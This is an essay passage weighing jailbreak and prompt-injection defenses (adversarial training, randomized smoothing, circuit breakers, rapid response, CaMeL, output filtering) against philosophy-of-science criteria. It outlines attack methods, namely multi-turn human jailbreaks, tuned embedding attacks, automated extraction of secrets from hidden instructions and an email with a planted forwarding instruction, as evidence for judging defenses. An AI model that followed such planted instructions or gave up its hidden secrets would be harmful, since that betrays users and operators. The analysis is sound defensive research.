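A third position is that jailbreak defense research is not a series of predictions, although both those who call it progressive and those who call it degenerating treat it as one. Lakatos wrote about theories of planets, atoms and light, which stay the same whatever physicists publish about them, but people build defenses, and other people then study them to find ways around them. Most of the arguments for this position come from an older dispute about whether computer security can be a science, in which the participants usually discuss Popper rather than Lakatos.

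### An opponent who adapts

Le Verrier's published calculations had no effect on Mercury's orbit, but attackers can learn from a paper that describes a defense. When a defense holds one year and fails the next, often the attackers have learned something and the defense has not changed. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke one detector only on their second tailored attempt. The detector was the same both times, so its poor final result partly reflects the two researchers getting better at attacking it.

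Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, present this objection before rejecting it. They quote the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks the field may differ from all others because "we have sentient opponents". Bridge builders face storms, but storms do not change in response to better bridges. Herley and van Oorschot answer that biologists also study things that change, such as pathogens, and that people in unscientific fields often claim their field is unique to avoid being held to scientific standards.

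Their answer shows that researchers can test claims about a changing opponent, but it doesn't settle how to interpret a failure. If an antibiotic stops working because bacteria have evolved, doctors don't conclude that they were wrong about how it used to kill them. Defense researchers likewise need to distinguish a change in the attacks from a mistake in their understanding of how a defense worked.

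Engineers also have a different aim from physicists, who want their theories to be true. A company wants a defense to prevent harm at a reasonable price. The library's filter for short questions may have yielded no predictions, but the library should still install it if nearly every troublesome reader copies the one trick it blocks.

### Problems solved and problems created

The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a measure of progress that does not depend on novel predictions. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he argued that science aims to solve problems. He proposed judging a theory by adding up the empirical problems it solves, with more weight for the important ones, and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. Research progresses if later theories do better by this measure than earlier ones. Laudan also did not require a permanent hard core, since he thought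 scientists could revise any part of their approach over time.

Laudan credits a theory for solving a problem even if the theorist designed it to do so. By this standard, the library's filter would count as progress because it stopped nearly all the losses to short questions. It would lose that credit if it also turned away many readers with innocent short questions.

In Laudan's scheme, an unsolved problem counts as an anomaly only after a rival theory has solved it, so a jailbreak that works on every chatbot would count against none of them. The techniques that beat Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests failed on the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so those techniques are now anomalies for the two weaker models. Laudan's scheme seems a sensible way to compare products.

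Solved problems are hard to count in security work. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining 67 techniques, so a developer who stopped all 1,500 attacks in the test could claim to have solved 1,500 problems, or 67, or one. A developer who blocks each new wording as it appears would also accumulate many solved problems, though this is what critics mean by degeneration. Laudan could reply that a slightly reworded jailbreak is an unimportant problem. But the best reason to call an attack important, apart from the damage it does, is that whatever stops it will also stop others, and whether a defense does that is Lakatos's question.

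### What an attack costs

Researchers can also measure how much effort a break takes. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an early attempt by two researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden. They lacked data on real intrusions, so they had students break into a system. The break-in times followed a roughly exponential distribution with an average of four hours.

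Under that distribution, the chance that the system survives *t* hours of attack by one student is *e*^(−*t*/4), which is 37% for four hours and 5% for twelve. If a hundred such students worked independently, the average wait for the first break-in would be a hundredth of four hours, or 2.4 minutes. An estimate of the effort an attack takes therefore means little without the number of people likely to try.

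Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes has an advantage over recording only which defenses are broken. It shows differences of degree, such as when a jailbreak that took minutes now takes hours. It also accounts for adaptation, because it includes the time attackers spend learning.

However, a defense can be hard to attack for a reason that does not last. Defenses that obfuscated gradients were hard to attack until Athalye and colleagues worked out how to approximate the gradient, which made attacking them easy. Anyone who had tracked the effort required up to 2017 would have recorded progress that disappeared within a year. To know whether an attack will stay hard, researchers need some account of why it is hard, and they need to test that account on attacks that were not used to develop it.

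### Harm avoided in use

The most direct measure of a defense is how much harm it prevents. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that work on image classifiers had little connection with harm. Most researchers assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to a given picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation in which an attacker would be limited this way and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from what a real attacker wants and can do.

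If this criticism is right, even a defense with a good record of novel predictions may show progress only at an artificial game. The criticism applies less to jailbreaks, because researchers usually let the attacker type anything, as real attackers can.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for robust models at all. They compare an ordinary model with accuracy *A* to a robust one with accuracy *A* − *z*. A share *p* of inputs are attacks, an ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

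*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*.

If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above *z* = *pA*, where *p* is the share of inputs that are not attacks and *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy on those inputs. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and attacks that make up 1% of inputs, that threshold is 94.05%. Training the robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend cheaper measures, such as making users register with a credit card, having people check a random sample of the model's decisions, and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working.

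Raff and colleagues discuss a tax office in China that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals fooled it with stolen photographs and deepfakes and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key, so the weakness of the face recognition would have mattered much less. They found a better case for robust models where attackers can obtain the model itself, as with antivirus software that anyone can install and take apart.

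The result depends heavily on the costs, as they acknowledge. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation allows the robust model to give up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon could cost far more than that. Most of the cost would fall on the public, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend too little on defenses.

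Harm avoided is also very hard to observe. Disasters are rare, so several years without one are weak evidence that a defense works. And if a chatbot refuses to help an attacker who then gets the same help from an open model, the defense has worked perfectly but prevented no harm. Raff and colleagues do not want their calculations to replace scientific judgment. They think research on attacks and defenses would be worth doing even if no real attack ever occurred, because it helps explain what models learn.

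### Claims that nobody can refute

Another objection is that many security claims cannot be tested. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that people can observe a system failing but cannot observe that it is secure, since it may fail later. One successful attack refutes the claim that a defense is sufficient. But the claim that a defense is necessary means that every system without it is insecure. To refute that, someone would have to observe that a system without the defense is secure, which is impossible.

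Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because someone might still guess his.

He concludes that security measures can only accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. One example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

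The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" has a similar problem. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes before then do not show that lifeboats are useless. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions occur and there is no difference, the claim is false.

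Jailbreak researchers can test whether a safeguard matters more easily than people who write password rules can, because they can remove one layer of a defense and attack what is left. Anthropic did this when it tested its model with and without the classifiers. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard also avoids the problem Herley describes, since a model passes or fails by how it responds to attacks rather than by which safeguards it contains.

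Herley's argument is a weaker objection to Lakatos's criteria than it might seem. Nobody can establish that all future attacks will fail, just as nobody can establish that all swans are white. But Lakatos wanted only some new predictions to be confirmed, and testing can confirm a prediction such as "most of these 500 unseen attacks will fail."

### The dispute over a science of security

Herley and van Oorschot extended the argument to security research. They complain that people who publish attacks often show that a system is insecure without stating which belief this refutes. Such a result is much less interesting if experts already doubted that the system was secure. The organizers of one workshop spent three years trying to get authors to state their hypotheses. They had almost no success, because enforcing the rule would have left them without papers.

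They use the discovery of Neptune as an example too, since astronomers could make it only by taking Newton's theory literally. A designer who leaves her assumptions unstated can explain away any failure, and then nobody learns from it.

The paper sparked debate, according to van Oorschot's *Science, Security and Academic Literature* (2017). In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply that it relies on an outdated philosophy of science. They argue that philosophers have largely moved on from falsification and now pay more attention to how scientists find mechanisms and combine several kinds of evidence. They think security is already a science, and that the useful question is why its results are so often unsatisfactory.

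People who make this case also don't worry that results in security expire quickly. An analyst can run a piece of malware in isolation, see which addresses it contacts and have other networks block them, all within about fifteen minutes. The list of addresses may soon be useless, but it took little time to produce. This is a good defense of a filter that blocks only this month's jailbreaks, because a small, short-lived result can still be sound.

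The reply works better against Popper than against Lakatos, who also thought that simple falsification was a poor description of science. Spring and colleagues ask why a scientific process keeps producing unsatisfactory results, which is close to what Lakatos asked about degenerating programmes. But unlike Lakatos, they don't offer a way to choose between two approaches that both produce results.

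### Block ciphers

Researchers in other parts of computer security have gone through long cycles of attack and repair, some of which produced lasting results. Block ciphers, which use a secret key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks, are the best example.

In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher that scrambled each block of data in four rounds. Others soon broke it. The designers moved to eight rounds and then let users choose the number. By 1991 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had shown how to break versions with up to 31 rounds faster than trying every key. Someone who looked only at FEAL would have seen a degenerating series of patches.

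Biham and Shamir's method, differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If some difference in the output appears too often, it gives away information about the key. Later designers turned this attack into a quantity they could calculate. In the cipher that became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, any pattern of differences has to pass through at least 25 small substitution tables in every four rounds. Each table lets a given difference through with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole pattern has a probability of at most

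(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

A block of 128 bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker could not collect enough pairs to notice the pattern. In the standard's first twenty years, nobody published a practical attack on the full cipher.

Such a calculation covers only the attacks it describes. The US government's *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1999) discusses a rival candidate, DFC, whose designers offered proofs of security against certain attacks. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC with differential methods that the proofs did not cover. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

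Cipher designers could build on each break because they have an exact definition of failure, they choose every part of the cipher, and they can add a few rounds with little loss of speed. Developers of language models have none of these advantages. They train a model instead of specifying its parts, and it must still understand ordinary language. For image classifiers, the nearest equivalent is randomized smoothing, which guarantees protection against all changes below a certain size, but there is no useful measure of size for jailbreaks. The discovery of obfuscated gradients gave researchers a better checklist for testing defenses, but no number to calculate while designing one.

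### Memory-corruption bugs

The history of memory corruption looks more like that of jailbreaks. In languages such as C, a faulty program can write data past the end of the space reserved for it, and an attacker can use this to take control of the computer. Engineers responded with a series of mitigations that placed secret values in memory to reveal overflows, stopped computers from running data as code, and shuffled the locations of things in memory.

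Attackers found ways around all of these. Herley and van Oorschot describe the most instructive case, return-oriented programming, in which attackers string together fragments of a program's own code. Engineers had assumed that attackers needed to insert malicious code to make a program do malicious things. The technique refuted an assumption behind many defenses, rather than just breaking another product.

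Languages such as Java and Rust offer a different solution by preventing a program from writing outside its own space, except where the programmer deliberately turns the protection off. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its engineers wrote more of their new code in such languages. Much older code is still in C, so the mitigations remain in use, and they still make attacks harder.

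In Lakatos's terms, a better programme overtook the mitigations. This was possible because a computer can check whether a program is writing outside its allotted memory without knowing what anybody intends. Systems such as CaMeL do something similar for prompt injection by fixing the assistant's actions before it reads any outside text. No comparable defense exists yet for jailbreaks. The same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, and no simple rule separates the two.

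### Scoring what designers claim

Lakatos's defenders can accept that a defense is not a theory, because they judge the prediction that designers make when they call the defense robust. That prediction is about attackers who will study the defense and adapt, so designers cannot blame a failure on adaptation. If designers mean only attackers with limited time, money or access, they can state those limits in the claim, much as cryptographers state how many operations an attack would need.

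*Guarantees in Security* (2024) supports this with a different part of Lakatos's work. He argued that even mathematical theorems develop through counterexamples, and the paper proposes that security claims should develop the same way.

Claims of this kind can be scored as forecasts. Suppose two teams each test a defense on ten kinds of attack that they did not use to build it. Before testing, one team gives a 95% chance that each kind will succeed less than a tenth of the time, and the other gives 70%. For both teams, seven of the ten predictions come true. A standard score for forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The confident team scores 0.27 and the cautious one 0.21. The confident team would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores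 0.25.

Researchers can tell whether attackers have improved or defenses have worsened by having the same attackers try both the old defense and the new one. Lakatos's criteria need only this comparison. A 2024 defense that 2026 methods can break may still have been an advance on the one before it, if those methods break the earlier one more easily.

The objection does show that confirmations in security go out of date. Neptune is still where the theory predicts, but a defense that stopped nine in ten new attacks last year may stop far fewer now. Researchers therefore have to keep retesting old defenses, even successful ones, but few have much reason to once a paper is out.

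Whether a research program is degenerating is a poor guide to which defense a company should install. Cost and harm are better measures for that decision, but they are less helpful to a researcher choosing what to work on for the next five years, because she needs to know which ideas are likely to handle attacks that do not exist yet.

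## Do defenses stop attacks they were not built for?

Under Lakatos's criteria, a defense earns credit for stopping held-out attacks, and earns more credit the less those attacks resemble the ones its designers used. Researchers have tested at least five approaches against held-out attacks. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing come from work on image classifiers. Circuit breakers, rapid response and designs that limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds are defenses for language models.

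### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*θ* stands for the classifier's parameters, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for the attacker's change to the image. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255. The attacker looks for the change in *S* that makes the loss *L* largest. The designer looks for parameters that keep these worst losses small on average, and E denotes that average. Training alternates between attacking each batch of images with a step-by-step gradient search and adjusting the classifier to label the altered images correctly.

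Nobody can compute the formula's inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues based their prediction on an experiment. They started the search from 100,000 random points around an image and repeated this for several images. The searches ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than this search, so a classifier trained against the search should resist all such attacks, including ones nobody had tried.

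This could easily have been wrong, because a classifier trained against an attack that needs less computation and takes one large step learned to handle that attack but showed no resistance to the longer search.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier built by Mądry and colleagues labeled 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not push it below the accuracy they had claimed. Two years later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. Many scored over ten points lower than their designers had reported. Mądry's classifier scored 44%, a drop of about three points. AutoAttack did not exist when the classifier was built, so this result was a success for the prediction Mądry and colleagues had made.

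RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 classifiers on its main CIFAR-10 list. The best one labels 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of ordinary images correctly. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, built it by taking a classifier that scored 73.71% on attacked images and adding a step that removes small variations in its internal signals. Most of the 31-point rise since 2018 came from larger networks and more training data, while the min-max formula did not change. Mądry and colleagues had said in 2017 that larger networks should do better, so the programme improved by following its own plan, as Lakatos asked.

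Further gains now take much more computation, though. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images to reach 74%. They fitted curves to many training runs and predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. People also get about 90% of the attacked images right, because the permitted changes sometimes alter a picture so much that it no longer fits its label. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. All 98 classifiers on Bunzel's list date from 2024 or earlier, which suggests that either progress or interest has slowed.

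### When the attacker makes a different kind of change

In all of those tests the attacker stayed inside *S*. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also tested attacks outside it. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, then let the attacker use a second kind of change as well. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under both. They also trained classifiers on both kinds of change from the start. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

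| What the attacker may do | Trained on slight changes to all pixels | Trained on both options |
|---|---|---|
| Change all pixels slightly | 71.0% | |
| Change all pixels slightly, or a few pixels a lot | 16.4% | 61.1% |
| Change all pixels slightly, or rotate and shift the image | 8.7% | 65.7% |
| Mix a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes | | 56.0% |

An image classifier that withstood 71% of the attacks it was trained on became nearly useless once the attacker could also tilt the image. Training on both kinds of attack recovered most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy fell again when the attacker combined them in one image, which the training had not included.

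Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some of this is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. A classifier chooses between two labels using one strong clue, which is usually right, and many weak clues, which are reliable only when added together. An attacker who can change every clue slightly can reverse all the weak ones but not the strong one, while an attacker who can change one clue a lot can reverse the strong one but hardly affects the sum of the others. Whatever the classifier relies on, its average error against the two attackers is at least one half, so it does no better than giving the same answer every time. The problem is evidently less severe for real photographs, since the classifiers trained on both attacks did much better than chance.

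Resistance to one attack carries over to others to some extent. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers on photographs and tested them with attacks that included artificial fog, snow and warping. They scored each classifier so that 100 roughly matches the best that training on the attack itself can achieve. An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 on six attacks it had never seen. Training against slight changes to all pixels, limited to 4/255, raised this average substantially, to 42.3, even though the unseen attacks were of quite different kinds. Beyond a moderate strength, however, this training made the classifier more specialized. Raising the limit to 32/255 increased its score on the attack used in training from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered its average on the unseen attacks to 31.8.

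Averages also make defenses look stronger than they are, since an attacker will choose whatever works best. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It found progress against the average attack, but every classifier did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst.

Recent work outside image classification has found much the same. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports on a spam filter trained on one way of inserting extra characters. On five other attacks of the same class, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on all of them, but it fell 19.8 points short on an attack that swaps letters for lookalikes. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training malware detectors against either of two families of attack gave no reliable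 protection against the other.

Adversarial training has a good record of novel predictions within its threat model but a poor one outside it. Most new kinds of attack have needed their own round of training, which is what degeneration would look like for this programme. For images, a designer can state the threat model's boundary in advance as a number, but for jailbreaks she would have to list the kinds of attack she means to cover.

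### Randomized smoothing

An ordinary classifier gives one label to one image. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, labels all the copies and returns the most common answer. The timeline's entry for 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, made this simple procedure important by attaching an exact guarantee to it. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the winning label gets a share *p*₁ of the copies, and no other label gets more than *p*₂. Then no change to the image smaller than

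*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

For example, let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let *σ* be 0.5. If 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "truck" and the other 10% get "car", then

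*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

This holds because the noisy copies form a cloud of points centered on the original image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the center of the cloud. If the move is small compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most copies of the altered image could just as well have come from the original. No classifier can then give very different answers to the two clouds. After a change of size 0.4, at least 68% of the copies must still get the label "truck". At 0.64 that minimum falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends.

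This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change, so the guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented, but only for changes up to size *R*. A change of size 0.65 may well fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. 0.64 is a small distance. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the limit on the leaderboard, is a change of size 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73.

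Adding more noise raises *σ* but makes the copies harder to recognize, which lowers *p*₁. The designer also has to estimate *p*₁ from a sample, so with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote guarantees a radius of only about 3.8*σ*, or 1.9 in this example. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could certify a correct label against changes of size up to 0.5 for 49% of the images.

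Lakatos would give little credit for each attack that fails inside the certified radius, because the mathematics already rules it out. He would give more credit for extending randomized smoothing to a problem it was not designed for. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee in a general form, which lets a designer choose the kind of noise and how to measure the distance between two noise distributions. It then adapts that guarantee to an attacker who corrupts the labels in the training data.

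The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks, erase-and-check, has the same strengths and limits. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed it in 2023. It removes words from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a plain harmful request, erase-and-check will also catch that request with any ending attached, up to a chosen length, including endings produced by automated searches. It gives no protection when an attacker rewords the request itself, as most people who write jailbreaks do.

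### Circuit breakers

Some researchers look for harmful processing inside the model instead of trying to separate harmful inputs from safe ones. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Andy Zou and colleagues reasoned that attackers may use any number of prompts, but they all want the model to produce harmful text. If producing that text always involves similar internal activations, disrupting those activations should stop every attack, whatever the prompt.

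They trained on two collections of text. One held harmful requests with harmful replies, and the other held ordinary conversations. Let *r*₀(*x*) be the original model's activations on a text *x*, and *r*(*x*) those of the model in training. The training reduces

- max(0, cos(*r*(*x*), *r*₀(*x*))) on harmful text, and
- the distance between *r*(*x*) and *r*₀(*x*) on ordinary text.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The activations therefore turn away from their old direction on harmful text, and the model usually stops partway or produces nonsense. The activations stay the same on ordinary text.

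Zou and colleagues trained their defense on text that contained no jailbreaks, so every attack in their tests was held out. Their prediction that the defense would still stop jailbreaks was far bolder than those most designers of defenses have offered. They tested two open models on a wide range of attacks, some of which used the models' parameters. The defense cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on one model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on the other, with little effect on performance on ordinary tasks.

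A few weeks later, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated one of the attacks, which alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model. It had succeeded less than 20% of the time in the original tests, but after they made a few simple changes to the search, it succeeded every time. Like many image defenses, this one had passed a test that used a badly tuned attack.

An attacker needs the model's parameters for that, which a chatbot's users do not have. But in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues had experienced people attack several defended models, including ones with circuit breakers, using only conversation over several turns. Their success rates exceeded 70% against defenses for which single-digit rates had been reported. In the 2025 study of twelve defenses, attacks got past circuit breakers on every request.

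Li and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which applies the min-max idea to the model's activations instead of the prompt. Developers search for the small change to the activations that causes the worst behavior, then train the model to behave well despite it. This avoids searching through text, but it also failed to stop people from getting harmful answers over several turns.

The claim that all routes to harmful text pass through the activations disrupted in training turned out to be false. The training text mostly showed a direct request followed by a direct reply, and a long conversation may lead the model to similar content through other activations. Still, circuit breakers made many fixed attacks much less effective without training on any of them, which few other defenses have done. By Lakatos's standard that was a progressive step, though the stronger claim was later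 refuted. Anthropic's probes have since used the same kind of internal signal more modestly, reading it without altering it.

### Rapid response

Developers of live products already patch their defenses when somebody reports a new attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues tried to turn patching into a general method. Once a developer sees a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then uses these variations to update the defense. Peng and colleagues compared five ways to do this, and retraining a safety classifier that screens inputs worked best.

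After one example of each jailbreak strategy, this method cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of those strategies, which the developer had not seen, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. If a strategy and an altered version of it had each worked on 30% of requests, the original would afterward work on about 0.1% and the altered version on about 2%.

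The altered versions were held-out attacks, but they closely resembled the ones the developer had seen. Peng and colleagues did not claim that a patch for one strategy would stop an unrelated one. Each patch therefore looks much like the library's filter for short questions, which did not work against the guessing game.

Now suppose the library's first programmer also writes a program that takes any one troublesome question, generates a thousand more like it and retrains the filter overnight. His current filter still won't stop the guessing game, but he can predict that the game will stop working the day after a reader first plays it, and that the short questions will stay blocked. This is a novel prediction because nobody had the guessing game in mind when he wrote the program. It could fail if the game is too varied to imitate from one example, or if the retrained filter stops blocking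 the short questions.

A general method of patching is therefore not ad hoc, even though each patch would be on its own. The patches are connected because they all follow from one plan, and the method makes testable claims as long as its designers state how many examples it needs, how long it takes and what will remain blocked. Without those details, the claim "we patch quickly" would be consistent with any result.

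Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* that defenders should also aim to recover quickly from new attacks, because researchers had not found a classifier that withstood many types of attack. The best one was 3.3% accurate against its worst attack. Under their definition, a defense may have an error rate of up to *δ*ᵤ when a new attack appears, but must reduce it to a smaller limit, *δ*ₖ, within a time Δ*t*. Throughout, it must keep the error rate on older attacks below *δ*ₖ. It must also stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

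The requirement about older attacks is hard to meet. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that image classifiers lose some of their resistance to old attacks when a designer simply trains them on the newest. They proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do against one attack than another. The limit depends on how far each attack can move the classifier's output scores, so they added a penalty on that movement to the training. As the proof suggested, a classifier trained with the penalty also did better on a type of attack it had not yet seen. Accuracy against the worst of three types rose by 5.48%, a small gain.

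Even if a company patches every jailbreak soon after finding it, gaps remain. If a new kind of jailbreak appears once a month and the company needs three days to notice and patch it, its product is exposed a tenth of the time. An attacker who keeps a technique private and uses it sparingly may never give the company an example to learn from. Quick patching may be acceptable for fraud or spam, where harm builds up over many attempts, but it is weak protection against someone who needs only one afternoon of help with a weapon.

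### Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a defense that does not try to recognize attacks. Its authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who have broken many defenses.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. One model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that finds the email, reads the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can only fill in the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules an engineer has written, such as "pay only accounts that the user has approved."

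If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the email cannot add one. The attacker can still put a false account number in the invoice, so the design needs labels and rules as well as a fixed program.

The guarantee resembles the one for randomized smoothing. It holds for every possible wording of the hidden text because it does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. But it covers only actions the rules forbid, so an attacker can still get the second model to give the user a false summary of a document. The rules can also be too loose to prevent some damage, or so strict that users face constant requests for approval and may learn to grant them without reading.

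On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel and banking tasks for assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant with no defense. Some requests cannot fit CaMeL's design, such as "do whatever the email asks", which requires the assistant to take its actions from the email.

The design trusts the user and distrusts everything else the assistant reads, so it does little against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The first model would write its program for the attacker. The design offers partial protection against jailbreaks that need tools, because an assistant that cannot connect to other people's computers can explain how to break into one but cannot carry out the break-in.

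### The April 2026 study of filtering in code

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, go further and conclude that only application code can enforce security. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, in an assistant's hidden instructions. A second language model then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten prompts a round and rewriting the best five for the next. The paper calls this prompt injection, although the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak.

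They tested nine configurations, including one with no defense. After 25 rounds, none of the defended configurations had revealed all of its hidden instructions, though most had begun to leak them. Over a longer run, all five that depended on a model's judgment broke. A screen on inputs lasted 39 rounds, security rules in the prompt lasted 49, and the best of the five, which repeats the rules at both ends of the prompt, lasted 277. They leaked almost nothing for long periods, then revealed nearly everything in a single reply. Only the two configurations with an output filter held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing pieces of the hidden instructions.

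The score of zero leaks is weak evidence for the filter because it was close to guaranteed. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when a reply contained, in its original form, a secret, the assistant's name or a run of seven or more words from the instructions. The filter blocks almost exactly the same things, so a reply that conveyed a secret in an altered form would pass the filter and also count as no leak. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, whose tools the paper recommends.

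Another of their results weakens the conclusion. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1. Revealing a single secret scores 0.3, so none of the attacks revealed one. Defenses that rely partly on a model worked fairly well together, at least over 5,000 attacks.

Harmful help has no exact definition that code could check, so a jailbreak defense that inspects replies has to use a model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* tested a defense in which the chatbot rereads its own reply without seeing the conversation that led to it. Combined with a reminder in the prompt, this check reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on one small model from 34.0% to 9.7%. When an attacker had ten tries, the success rate was 45.0%, compared with 74.3%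 for the undefended model. The defense clearly helped against attacks written specifically to beat it, but it was far from stopping them.

An earlier version of the same defense used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier labeled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of successful attacks. When a defense depends on a model to detect danger, attacks tend to get through where the model misses it.

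### What would settle the question

CaMeL and randomized smoothing have the firmest claims, because each limits its claim using something a computer can measure without understanding meaning. CaMeL uses the source of a piece of text, and randomized smoothing uses the distance between two images. Adversarial training has done well within a limit of that kind, but without a proof. Circuit breakers have no such limit, and their designers predicted the most and had the most refuted. Rapid response avoids the problem because it is meant only to recover after an attack. Constitutional Classifiers also blocked disguises absent from their training data, but they lack a measurable limit because, like circuit breakers, they depend on recognizing harm.

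Different tests would therefore decide the matter for each approach.

| Approach | Deciding test | Result that would count in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attack a trained model with kinds of attack that nobody had invented when the training ended | Clear gains over an untrained model on most of the new kinds |
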